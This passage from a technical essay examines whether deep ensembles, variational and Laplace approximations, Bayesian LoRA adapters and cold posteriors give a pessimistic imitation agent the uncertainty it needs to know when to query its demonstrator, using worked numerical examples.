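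A theorem about simplified networks supports the same conclusion. In *random-feature* models, only the last layer learns and the rest stays random. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) proves that the average of infinitely many such models, each with more parameters than data, gives exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Averaging many such models is then no better than using a larger one. The theorem does not cover the minimum over members, which a pessimistic agent uses, but it weakens any argument for ensembles based on their better average forecasts.

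*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested ensembles of networks that process data about linked objects, such as road sensors. The members started independently but made very similar predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew. On the shifted data, using an ensemble improved the probability score by less than 3%. On a traffic dataset, a Gaussian process that expressed much more epistemic uncertainty scored better, so the networks agreed even though they still had more to learn.

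### When better training removes all disagreement

Young also built a case in which an ensemble's members should disagree strongly but perfect training makes them agree. There are two kinds of input. For the first, the label is a fair coin flip. For the second, a hidden bit decides whether the label is 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1. The ensemble must predict labels for the second kind, but all the data are of the first kind and carry no information about the hidden bit.

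Suppose the robot's demonstrator chooses at random on dry days, and on icy days strongly prefers either the ramp or the stairs. Every record comes from a dry day. The exact posterior gives equal weight to the two possible icy-day preferences, which disagree by 0.368 nats. An imitator with both models would ask on the first icy day with probability 0.8.

Young trained ensembles of eight networks to minimize their prediction error over the possible values of the hidden bit. The best single forecast was 50–50, so every network learned to give it. Disagreement among the networks fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035, while the true value stayed at 0.368. An imitator that relied on these networks would mistake its own complete lack of knowledge for randomness in the demonstrator's behavior, and would almost never ask. Eight draws from the exact posterior would have included both preferences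 99% of the time.

The networks' forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so no calibration test would detect the problem. More records from dry days cannot help either. If the icy-day preference were absolute, a single answer on an icy day would be enough to identify it, but nothing prompts the imitator to query then.

This failure applies to networks that learn across many problems to output an average over hypotheses, such as the transformer that Tan and colleagues used for bandits. A network trained on one fixed dataset is closer to Young's linear case, where disagreement depends on the starting values. The exact epistemic uncertainty does not appear in the formula for the ensemble's disagreement in either case. Repeated training samples the networks that training can produce, and these samples match the posterior only under special conditions.

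### Looking for the missing dissenter

Christiano's objection about compute can be partly answered. Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network by training masks that switched parts of it off. Their disagreement nearly matched that of a fully trained ensemble of the same width. For some large vision models, removing a final averaging step gave 49 separate predictions from a single network, without retraining. These predictions better indicated which answers were accurate but were less well calibrated. Disagreement can therefore survive inside a network even when the output doesn't show it, and recovering it need not take as much compute as running 50 networks. But the parts share a single training run, so they are unlikely to include a model that this run had no tendency to find.

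Sampling more networks, or parts of networks, would still almost never find a model with a weight of $10^{-13}$. Another of Kosoy's suggestions in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* is to train a dissenting model deliberately instead of relying on chance to find one. For each prediction, developers would train a second network to fit all the past data but predict the opposite. They would then compare how long the two networks took to train, or how large their parameters became, as rough signs of which was more plausible. If the dissenting network seemed nearly as plausible as the original, the agent would ask.

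Such a search could find an unlikely model in one training run instead of trillions, but it would need a good estimate of that model's weight. A large network can usually fit the past data together with any prediction, so a dissenting model nearly always exists, and an agent that counted every one would never stop asking. Mingard and colleagues used Gaussian processes to estimate the posterior probabilities of particular functions far too rare to sample, though classification required a further approximation. Their method gives the weight of an already specified function, and only on a chosen set of inputs. The search would still have to find the right dissenting model, and if gradient descent found an implausible one when a plausible one existed, the agent would act without asking.

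## Variational and Laplace approximations

Variational and Laplace approximations usually put a Gaussian distribution over a network's parameters. Unlike a deep ensemble, which gives zero weight to every network that is not a member, a Gaussian gives some weight to every region of parameter settings, so it never completely excludes the true model. However, the weight far from the center can be too small to help a pessimistic agent.

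### Fitting a Gaussian during training

The most common variational approximation, called mean-field, gives each parameter its own independent Gaussian. For a network with a million parameters, training must find a million means and a million standard deviations.

The aim is to minimize the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which can be tiny even when $q$ omits the true model. Nobody can compute it directly for a large network, because it contains the denominator of Bayes' rule. Writing $\phi$ for the parameters and $D$ for the data, the logarithm of that denominator splits into two parts:

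$$\log p(D) = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim q}\left[\log p(D\mid\phi)\right]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{prior})\Big)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{posterior})$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the part in large parentheses lowers the last term by the same amount. This part is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and a computer can estimate it by sampling. It rises as settings drawn from $q$ fit the data better, and falls as $q$ moves away from the prior.

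At each training step, the computer draws a random number for every parameter, multiplies it by that parameter's standard deviation and adds the mean. It runs the network with the resulting parameters, then adjusts the means and standard deviations to raise the ELBO. After training, an imitator can draw the models in its top set the same way, but a few draws, like a small ensemble, rarely include an unlikely model.

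### Fitting a Gaussian after training

The Laplace approximation needs no special training. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, recommend it as cheap and competitive, and describe these steps:

1. Train the network as usual, with a penalty on large parameters. The penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, so the solution $\hat\phi$ is a local peak of the posterior.
2. Compute the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at $\hat\phi$. It shows how quickly the fit worsens as the parameters move in each direction.
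3. Use the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\hat\phi, H^{-1})$, which is narrow where the loss curves sharply and wide where the loss is flat.

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters has $10^{12}$ entries. Engineers therefore approximate it from first derivatives (the Gauss–Newton matrix), split it into blocks, or apply the Laplace approximation to only some of the parameters. Most practical versions cover only the last layer, according to the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026).

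Predictions often come from a linearized network, in which the output $f$ changes in a straight line as the parameters change. If $J(x)$ contains the slopes of the output at $\hat\phi$ for an input $x$, then

$$f_\phi(x)\approx f_{\hat\phi}(x)+J(x)(\phi-\hat\phi) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(f_{\hat\phi}(x),\; J(x)H^{-1}J(x)^\top\right)$$

*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) argues that the Gauss–Newton matrix is the curvature of a linearized version of the network, so predictions should use that version too. In the paper's experiments, this corrected much of the Laplace approximation's well-known poor fit.

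### A worst case without sampling

The linearized form gives a pessimistic agent something that an ensemble cannot, a formula for the worst case. Suppose the delivery robot's network outputs the log odds of the ramp over the stairs, with mean $\hat f$ and standard deviation $s$. Let the top set be every parameter setting within $k$ standard deviations of the center. The log odds in this set run from exactly $\hat f-ks$ to $\hat f+ks$. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log odds into a probability, the imitator asks with probability

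$$\theta_q=\sigma(\hat f+ks)-\sigma(\hat f-ks)$$

For $\hat f=0$ and $k=2$, this is 0.10 when $s=0.1$ and 0.76 when $s=1$.

Choosing $k=8$ takes no extra computation, whereas finding a model that far out by sampling would take quadrillions of draws. If the posterior really had this form, and the truth were a random draw from the prior, the chance that the log odds of the true policy would ever leave the eight-standard-deviation range during the travel agency's 32,768 steps would be at most $4\times10^{-11}$. This probability is an average over possible truths, so the result is weaker than the containment guarantee, which holds for any true model on the list.

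A designer can't choose $k$ by requiring the top set to hold 95% of the weight, as the reward-seeking agent's β would. In a million dimensions, nearly all of a Gaussian's weight lies about 1,000 standard deviations from its center. The top set would need $k\approx1{,}001$ to hold 95% of the weight, and an imitator using that set would almost always ask.

For the reward-seeking agent, the formula gives a plan's worst-case value. The standard deviation in the formula can be large for an event that has never happened, even one nobody has thought of. But at $k=8$, a plan with an expected value of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a worst-case value of 0.1, whereas the zero-reward variant would give zero.

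### A posterior with two peaks

All of this assumes that the posterior has one peak. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) points out that the posterior of a real network may have several.

In the simplest case, the network has one parameter. Its posterior is a mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1, one centered at 0 with weight 0.9 and the other at 10 with weight 0.1. Models near 0 assign probability 0.7 to the ramp, and models near 10 assign it 0.4. An imitator that keeps both kinds of model asks with probability 0.3.

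| Distribution | Mean and standard deviation | KL(q‖p), in nats | Weight beyond 5, on the smaller peak's side | Chance that ten draws include a model from that side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | Two peaks | 0 | 0.1 | 65% |
| Best variational Gaussian | 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.0000003 | 0.0003% |
| Laplace, if training ends at 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.0000003 | 0.0003% |
| Laplace, if training ends at 10 | 10 and 1 | 2.3 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 100% |
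| Gaussian with the posterior's own mean and variance | 1 and 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 66% |

The best variational Gaussian covers one peak because $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ heavily penalizes weight in the empty space between the peaks. An imitator that draws ten models from this Gaussian has about a three-in-a-million chance of including one from the smaller peak's side, so it almost never queries. If the true policy is in the smaller peak, containment fails in practice.

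The linearized formula does not help, because it uses only the slopes at 0. If all models near 0 give the ramp exactly 0.7, those slopes are zero and the imitator never asks, whatever the value of $k$.

If training happens to end at 10, the Laplace approximation drops the peak with 90% of the weight. Perfect optimization would not always prevent this. If the peak at 10 were less than a ninth as wide as the other, it would be taller, and the most probable setting would lie there.

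The Gaussian in the last row errs in the other direction, putting 36% of its weight between 2 and 8, where the exact posterior has 2%. Models in that range fit the data badly and may predict anything, so they can make the agent query when the data have already settled the question.

More parameters make the problem much worse. Suppose two peaks of a million-parameter network differ by two standard deviations in each parameter. A Gaussian centered on one peak gives the region closer to the other a weight of about $10^{-217{,}000}$, which is positive but too small to make any practical difference to an agent.

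More answers from the demonstrator could raise the smaller peak's weight in the exact posterior. The best variational Gaussian moves to that peak only once the weight passes one half, and a fit that starts from the previous solution may not move even then. Sampling methods can also get stuck. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (Sahin, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a common measure of a sampler's progress can be small even when the sampler gives separated peaks the wrong weights. A developer could place a Gaussian on each member of a deep ensemble, which would cover several peaks, but only those that training finds.

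### Too little uncertainty between clusters of data

Mean-field approximations can be too narrow even near a single solution. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved this in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If two inputs lie on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it, then the output variance at any point on the line closer to the origin than both inputs cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two inputs. The same limit holds on some other lines. It applies to every mean-field Gaussian, so a better optimizer or a different prior cannot remove it.

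This is because the output is a sum of many hidden units, each multiplied by its own parameter. When these parameters are independent, their contributions to the variance add up. For fixed first-layer parameters, each contribution is a convex function of the input, so the total variance between two inputs cannot exceed the larger of its values at those inputs. Correlations between parameters could reduce the variance near the data but not in the gaps between, but the mean-field family has no correlations.

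Suppose the robot's demonstrator has carried many light parcels and many heavy ones, but no medium ones, and the network's log odds have a standard deviation of 0.1 at both known weights. Where the theorem applies, the approximation's standard deviation for a medium parcel is at most 0.14. If the exact posterior's standard deviation is ten times that bound and the mean log odds are zero, the formula with $k=2$ gives a query probability of 0.89 for the exact posterior and at most 0.14 for the approximation. This threatens containment because the robot usually acts alone in cases that the data don't settle.

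With two hidden layers, mean-field Gaussians can in theory represent any continuous pattern of means and variances, but Foong and colleagues found that training doesn't select the accurate ones. Between two clusters of data, they often measured standard deviations about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. When they started from a solution with the right uncertainty, training to raise the ELBO moved the network away from it.

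They also tested a task that resembles the imitator's choice of when to ask. A learner received five labeled examples from a dataset about ship engines, then requested 50 more labels, always for the example it was most uncertain about. The table shows its typical error, scaled so that always guessing the average gives about 1.

| | Chose its own examples | Received random examples |
|---|---|---|
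| Gaussian process (exact inference), one hidden layer | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field, one hidden layer | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field, four hidden layers | 0.31 | 0.32 |

With one hidden layer, the mean-field learner did far worse than random querying. It never queried many of the clusters, including all those nearest the center of the data.

### Too much uncertainty where the data are

Mean-field inference underestimates uncertainty about a model's parameters but not always about its predictions, a distinction often missing from textbooks, which commonly state that it underestimates uncertainty. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) proved that, for linear regression with a Gaussian prior of equal width in every direction, the mean-field predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is never smaller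 than the exact one; it is usually larger.

Suppose two of the robot's sensors have always given equal readings, and each sensor's parameter has a prior variance of 1. The data constrain the sum of the two parameters but not their difference. The best mean-field approximation gives each parameter a variance equal to the inverse of its diagonal entry in the exact inverse covariance matrix. If the data reduce the exact variance to 0.01 for inputs of length 1 with equal readings, the approximation gives the following variances. The last column extends the example to 1,024 sensors that have always agreed.

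| Input of length 1 | Exact variance | Mean-field, 2 sensors | Mean-field, 1,024 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors agree, as in all past data | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| Sensors disagree, with readings that sum to zero | 1 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

With two sensors, the approximate variance is twice the correct value in familiar situations and one-fiftieth of it when the sensors disagree. The robot would therefore ask somewhat too often about things it knows and far too rarely about things it doesn't. With 1,024 sensors, the approximation has learned almost nothing, and its variance in familiar situations is 91 times the correct value. Odgers and colleagues proved that in an extreme case of this kind, the mean-field variance returns to the prior variance as the number of parameters grows.

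The excess uncertainty threatens the limited-querying guarantee. In this example, with n sensors, the approximation needs n times as much data as the exact posterior to become equally confident. Queries would still become rarer, but this could take much longer.

The theorem covers only linear regression. As a first check on neural networks, Odgers and colleagues fitted two networks to the same curve. The one with 512 units per layer showed much more uncertainty near the data than the one with 16. They also found that no single temperature corrects the errors on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because familiar inputs need a colder posterior.

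### Wide networks that ignore the data

In a neural network, the approximation can also lose the mean prediction. *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2022) proved that the predictions of the best mean-field Gaussian approach those of the prior as the hidden layers get wider. The result requires a fixed dataset, the standard scaling of each layer's output to its width, and an odd activation function, such as the hyperbolic tangent, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. The full result also assumes Gaussian noise, but for yes-or-no labels the mean and variance of the network's output still approach their prior values.

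The cause is the penalty in the ELBO for moving away from the prior. The best approximation must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's, so its penalty is bounded, and the bound doesn't grow with the network's width. With an odd activation function, a hidden unit contributes nothing on average until both its incoming and outgoing parameters move away from the prior. For one hidden layer of $M$ units, the average output can therefore move from its prior value by at most a constant times the penalty divided by $\sqrt{M}$. Coker and colleagues trained networks on two points with values −1 and +1, and the average prediction of networks with more than about 1,000 units stayed within roughly 0.01 of the prior's.

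If the prior standard deviation of the log odds is 1, an imitator with such a network queries the demonstrator with probability 0.76 when $k=2$ and the mean log odds are zero, however clear the demonstrator's past answers were. This threatens the limited-querying guarantee but not containment.

For a network of fixed width, enough data can overcome the penalty. Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, calculated when this can begin for linear networks with one hidden layer. With ten independent inputs, noise of variance 1 and a true coefficient vector of length about 1, the data have no effect on a network with a million hidden units when there are fewer than 3,200 examples. Reducing the penalty can restore either the correct mean or the correct variance in very wide networks, but no schedule they studied restores both.

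ReLU is not an odd function, and Coker and colleagues constructed a dataset on which wide ReLU networks do not return to the prior. In their experiments, however, wider ReLU networks also tended to fit the data worse. Their numerical bounds are too loose to be informative for networks of ordinary width.

### Confidence far from the data

Laplace approximations have their own guarantee for unfamiliar inputs. Multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes an ordinary ReLU classifier almost completely confident. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian over the parameters, or over only those in the last layer, keeps a two-class network's confidence below a limit less than one. Far from the data, the mean and standard deviation of the log odds both grow in proportion to the distance, and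 the confidence depends on their ratio.

The limit may be only slightly below one. For a last-layer Gaussian with mean vector $\mu$ and smallest variance $\lambda$ in any direction, it is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi\lambda/8}}\right)$$

With $\|\mu\|=5$, this is 0.69 if $\lambda=100$ and 0.9997 if $\lambda=1$. The theorem holds for any Gaussian, whether or not it resembles the posterior. Designers can lower the confidence by assuming a wider prior after training, but this also makes the network less certain about familiar inputs.

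The theorem also concerns the average forecast, whereas the imitator uses the minimum, so the same Gaussian, with the same proven limit on confidence, can lead to no queries or almost constant queries, depending on $k$. Suppose that far from the data the mean log odds are three times their standard deviation. The average forecast's confidence then levels off at 99.2%. With $k=2$, the whole range of log odds is positive and rises with distance, so the imitator becomes certain of its action and stops querying. With $k=8$, the range extends ever further in both directions, so the imitator almost always queries.

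Kristiadi and colleagues consider it an advantage that the approximation never changes which of two classes the network predicts, because this preserves accuracy. But for containment, the agent needs the model that would have ranked the other action higher. A dangerous situation can also be close to the data, since an icy ramp may look almost the same as a dry one.

### Adapters for language models

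For large language models, researchers now usually apply these methods to adapters. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), engineers freeze a trained parameter matrix $W_0$ and learn a small correction $BA$, so the layer uses $W_0+BA$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 8, the thin matrices $A$ and $B$ together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which places a Laplace approximation on the trained adapters of LLaMA2-7B. The variational method BLoB learns a mean-field Gaussian over the adapter matrix $A$ during fine-tuning but, according to *C-LoRA* (2025), models no uncertainty in the other adapter matrix, $B$. Later methods model uncertainty in even fewer variables. ScalaBL uses one random variable per unit of rank. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large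 Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026), Zhang, Ren and colleagues present DALorRA, which randomly switches each rank component on or off.

| Method | Part with a distribution | Part without uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | A and B | The original model |
| BLoB | A | B and the original model |
| ScalaBL | One number per unit of rank | A, B and the original model |
| DALorRA | One on–off switch per unit of rank | A, B and the original model |

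Laplace-LoRA's rank-8 adapters for LLaMA2-7B contain about 4.5 million parameters, less than 0.1% of the model. All sampled models share the rest. If the original model contains an error that the fine-tuning data do not reveal, every sample is likely to repeat it, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

These methods improve calibration, which researchers often measure by the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this gap by up to 84% in models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, using about 20% more training compute than ordinary LoRA.

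But simpler methods can also achieve good calibration. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared the main adapter methods with temperature scaling, which divides a single network's log odds by one fitted number. (This differs from the temperature of a cold posterior.) On a standard question-answering test, temperature scaling was competitive with BLoB at every model size. An imitator with a single rescaled network would never ask, so calibration tests of this kind cannot show whether a method supports queries.

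On a test with two possible answers, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76% but worsened the average log loss, which heavily penalizes confident errors, from 1.66 to 2.61. Always assigning 50% to each answer would give a log loss of 0.69.

Samplawski and colleagues found more support for Bayesian adapters when the models chose which examples people would label. The Bayesian methods started with ten examples and used disagreement among their posterior samples to choose more. All except Laplace-LoRA gave better probability forecasts than the ordinary adapters. They suspect that Laplace-LoRA estimated the curvature poorly because it had so few examples. An imitator would also have few examples at the start of its training, so it could have the same problem. With much larger training sets, the Bayesian and ordinary methods performed about equally.

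Another method in the comparison, Training-Free Bayesianization, adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter and searches for the highest noise level that keeps performance on a chosen dataset within a set tolerance. An imitator's query rate would therefore depend partly on this tolerance, much as an ensemble's depends on the scale of its starting values.

Good predictions may not require uncertainty over more than the last layer. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) found no case in theory where a last-layer approximation fits worse than one over the whole network, although the analysis covers only networks with random initial parameters. But if the frozen layers represent an icy ramp and a dry ramp identically, any last layer gives the same output for both. Models drawn from a distribution over the last layer therefore cannot predict differently for the icy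 ramp while agreeing about the dry one.

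## The cold-posterior effect

The cold-posterior effect is the finding that Bayesian neural networks often predict better when developers sharpen the posterior by lowering its temperature. This is surprising because, if the models and the prior are right, no other weighting of the models predicts better on average than the exact posterior. The effect must therefore come from wrong models, a wrong prior or a poor approximation. It also creates a conflict for designers of pessimistic agents, because the sharpening that improves predictions removes plausible models from the top set.

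### Cooling everything or only the likelihood

The temperature $T$ can apply to the whole posterior or only to the likelihood $p(D\mid\phi)$, which is the probability that a network with parameters $\phi$ gives to the data. Before rescaling, the weight of $\phi$ is

$$\text{full cooling: } \big[p(D\mid\phi)\,p(\phi)\big]^{1/T} \qquad\qquad \text{likelihood cooling: } p(D\mid\phi)^{1/T}\,p(\phi)$$

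At $T=0.1$, both versions count every observation ten times. After seeing its demonstrator take the ramp once, an imitator updates as if it had seen this ten times. Full cooling also raises the prior to the tenth power, which widens the gaps between the models' prior weights.

The distinction between full cooling and likelihood cooling is minor with a Gaussian prior over parameters. In *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, Aitchison (2020) points out that full cooling is then equivalent to likelihood cooling with the prior variance multiplied by $T$. The choice matters much more for a list of models with unequal prior weights.

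Variational methods usually cool the likelihood. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* proves in an appendix that multiplying the penalty in the ELBO by a number below one is equivalent to cooling the likelihood. The main text lists published multipliers from 1/2 down to 0.00001. It also lists four earlier studies that sampled at low temperatures, two of them because of errors in their code. A developer who reuses such code could unknowingly build an agent with a cold posterior.

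### The experiments of 2020

Wenzel and colleagues tested a 20-layer image classifier, trained on 50,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and a text classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. For the image classifier, they ran a noisy-gradient sampler for 1,500 passes through the data and averaged the predictions of 27 sampled networks.

At $T=1$ this average classified 88.2% of new images correctly, compared with 92.2% for a single network with ordinary training. Forecasts improved markedly once $T$ fell below 0.1, and even at $T=0.0001$ the average beat the single network. The text classifier did best with $T$ between about 0.01 and 0.2. Lowering $T$ below 1 improved calibration as well as accuracy.

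Wenzel and colleagues then looked for faults in their sampler. On small networks with artificial data, it agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and $T=1$ was best, as theory requires when the model is right. Neither using larger batches, which make the gradients less noisy, nor extrapolating to infinitely many samples removed the effect. They found more reason to suspect the prior, because a network drawn at random from it put most photographs into the same few classes. But changing the prior's variance did not help, and the effect grew stronger in deeper and wider networks.

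### Augmented images and overstated noise

The effect disappeared when Izmailov and colleagues reran the original code without data augmentation (randomly flipping or shifting the training images). Their own long sampling runs at $T=1$, also without augmentation, beat both ordinary training and an ensemble of 50 networks on the same two tasks.

Wenzel and colleagues had tried something similar, removing both augmentation and a technique that ties the images in a batch together. The gap shrank, with accuracy of 87.1% at $T=1$ and 87.8% at $T=0.0193$, and the probability forecasts scored nearly the same. They called the result slightly inconclusive and argued that the text classifier had shown the effect without augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues found no effect with the text classifier either.

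Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, explain why augmentation matters. The standard likelihood for classification has no setting for how often labels are wrong. They show that it treats each label as a single count added to a uniform prior over the class probabilities. If nothing else were known, the average confidence in the label of a training image would be $2/(C+1)$ with $C$ classes. Cooling raises the count from 1 to $1/T$, which gives

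$$\frac{1+1/T}{C+1/T}$$

Augmentation has the opposite effect because the usual code averages the log-likelihood over the augmented versions of an image, which makes each version count as only a fraction of an observation. The table shows the formula's results for ten classes.

| How a training image counts | Average confidence in its label |
|---|---|
| Once (T = 1) | 18% |
| Ten times (T = 0.1) | 55% |
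| 100 times (T = 0.01) | 92% |
| As ten augmented versions, each counted one-tenth | 11% |

A real network is more confident than this, since its parameters link the images to one another. But almost every label in CIFAR-10 is right, so a likelihood that assumes noisy labels fits the data too loosely, and cooling tightens the fit. Kapoor and colleagues replaced that likelihood with one that includes an explicit noise level. At $T=1$, with data augmentation, the new likelihood performed as well as cooling or better.

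The fit between explanation and remedy is good evidence, but it doesn't cover every case. Kapoor and colleagues report that Nabarro and others still found the effect after properly building augmentation into the likelihood, by averaging the network's outputs over the augmented versions of each input. They also cite Adlam and others, who produced a cold-posterior effect with exact inference in a Gaussian process just by misjudging the noise level.

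### Labels that several people agreed on

Aitchison had proposed a different reason for the clean labels. The people who assemble image collections discard ambiguous pictures. Suppose $S$ people label each picture independently, and it enters the collection only if all of them agree. The probability of a unanimous label is the single-person probability multiplied by itself $S$ times:

$$P(\text{all } S \text{ choose } y \mid x,\phi) = P(\text{one chooses } y \mid x,\phi)^S$$

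This is likelihood cooling with $T=1/S$, which here follows from Bayes' rule. Modeling the label as one person's opinion gives the evidence too little weight.

Aitchison tested the idea on Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers had classified each galaxy. He used two training sets of 2,500 images, one of galaxies chosen at random and the other of galaxies with the most agreement among volunteers. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the high-agreement set and by about 20% on the random one. In a second test, a network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures showed a large effect with one label per picture but almost none with about 50. Adding random errors to the labels first removed the effect and then reversed it.

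Supplying 50 labels multiplies the likelihood much as cooling does, so the second test was almost certain to come out as it did. Aitchison accepts this but replies that a Bayesian should use all the labels anyway. The label-noise test fits Kapoor and colleagues' account equally well. Neither account easily explains very low temperatures, since $T=0.0001$ would require 10,000 people to agree. Aitchison expects several causes to act together, and advises anyone who needs a very low temperature to suspect a problem with the inference or the prior.

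Curation would seldom justify cooling the posterior for an imitator, because the imitator's record contains one action per query from one demonstrator, with nothing discarded. The argument would apply if developers trained the imitator on demonstrations that several experts had all approved, but those data would describe what the experts agree on rather than what the demonstrator does.

### Priors and underfitting

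The evidence on priors is mixed. Fortuin and others found that the parameters of trained networks have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and that heavy-tailed priors weaken the effect in fully connected networks. Kapoor and colleagues note that such priors did not remove the effect in convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, trained with data augmentation. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, extend this work with a prior that gives all the connections into a unit a shared variance budget. They argue that heavy tails are preferable partly because they reduce the cold-posterior effect.

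A further account blames underfitting, meaning that the posterior at $T=1$ fits even the training data too loosely. Yijie Zhang and others put the claim in a title, *If there is no underfitting, there is no cold posterior effect*. Arnstad and colleagues summarize *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (2024) in similar terms, as tracing the effect to wrong models that underfit or exaggerate noise. The mathematics of likelihood cooling supports part of this. If $\mathbb{E}_T$ and $\mathrm{Var}_T$ are the mean and variance over the cooled posterior, then

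$$\frac{d}{d(1/T)}\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[\log p(D\mid\phi)\big] = \mathrm{Var}_T\big[\log p(D\mid\phi)\big] \ge 0$$

Cooling therefore always improves the average fit to the training data. It can improve forecasts on new data only while the model underfits, that is, while fitting the training data more closely still improves those forecasts. But underfitting is more a symptom than a cause, because data augmentation, an overestimated noise level and a poor prior can each produce it.

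### A cold-posterior effect with the right model

Odgers and colleagues found the effect in linear regression with a correct prior, a correct likelihood and no data augmentation. The mean-field approximation caused it, as its variance is too large for inputs like the training data. In their setting, full cooling leaves the average prediction unchanged and multiplies every variance by $T$.

In the earlier example of two sensors that had always agreed, the mean-field variance for familiar inputs was 0.02 and the exact variance was 0.01, so a temperature of 1/2 corrects the error. When the sensors disagree, the mean-field variance is still 0.02 but the exact variance is 1, so the right temperature would be 50. Suppose the mean log odds are zero and the top set extends two standard deviations either way. The imitator should then ask with probability 0.76 when the sensors disagree. The mean-field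 approximation gives 0.14, and cooling to $T=1/2$ lowers this to 0.10. A developer who tuned the temperature on familiar data would therefore improve the forecasts there but make the agent even less likely to ask when the sensors disagree, which is when it needs to.

In very wide networks, mean-field inference stops the average prediction from responding to the data too, and likelihood cooling corrects this before it corrects the variance. Zhang and Randrianarisoa show that, in linear networks with $M$ hidden units, the average prediction starts to respond to the data at temperatures of order $1/\sqrt{M}$, but the variance stays at its prior value until $T$ is of order $1/M$. With a million units, these temperatures are roughly 0.001 and 0.000001. At 0.001, an imitator could predict well and still query as often as an untrained one. Zhang and Randrianarisoa refer readers to the 2026 *Primer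 on Bayesian Neural Networks* by Arbel and others for a survey of the whole debate.

### When forecasts barely depend on the temperature

In many ordinary statistical models, it is impossible even in principle to find the best temperature from forecasts. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) proved in *Predictive performance of power posteriors* that forecasts at any two fixed temperatures become indistinguishable as data accumulate, whether or not the model is right. The theorem requires the posterior to concentrate around one best parameter setting.

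Suppose someone estimates the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 from 1,000 observations, starting from a flat prior. The forecast for the next observation has a standard deviation of 1.0005 at $T=1$ and 1.00005 at $T=0.1$. No realistic test could distinguish these forecasts. But a mean that lies three standard deviations of the $T=1$ posterior from the center has 1% of the peak's density at $T=1$ and $3\times10^{-20}$ of it at $T=0.1$, so a pessimistic agent would treat the two posteriors very differently.

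Small samples are an exception. Three flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time all land tails 6% of the time, and the $T=0$ limit then gives heads a probability of zero. An imitator often has about this little data on unusual situations.

McLatchie and colleagues say that neural networks never meet the assumptions of their theorem, because many different parameter settings can fit the data equally well. The theorem therefore does not explain the four-point gap that Wenzel and colleagues measured. McLatchie and colleagues suspect that a similar result holds under much weaker assumptions.

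### What temperature does to the guarantees

The proofs for the two pessimistic agents assume $T=1$. The results in this table are extensions of those proofs, and the steps follow.

| | Chance that the imitator's top set ever loses the truth | Limited querying | Weight of a zero-reward variant relative to the truth, if it is 0.001 in the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | At most α/w | Holds | 0.001 |
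| Whole posterior cooled to T = 0.1 | At most α^0.1/w | Holds with the same bound | 10⁻³⁰ |
| Likelihood cooled, any T below 1 | Can be 1 | Can fail | 0.001 |
| Likelihood warmed, any fixed T above 1 | At most α/w | Holds with a larger bound | 0.001 |

Under full cooling, a model with exact posterior weight $p(\nu)$ gets the weight

$$q(\nu) = \frac{p(\nu)^{1/T}}{\sum_{\nu'}p(\nu')^{1/T}} \ge p(\nu)^{1/T}$$

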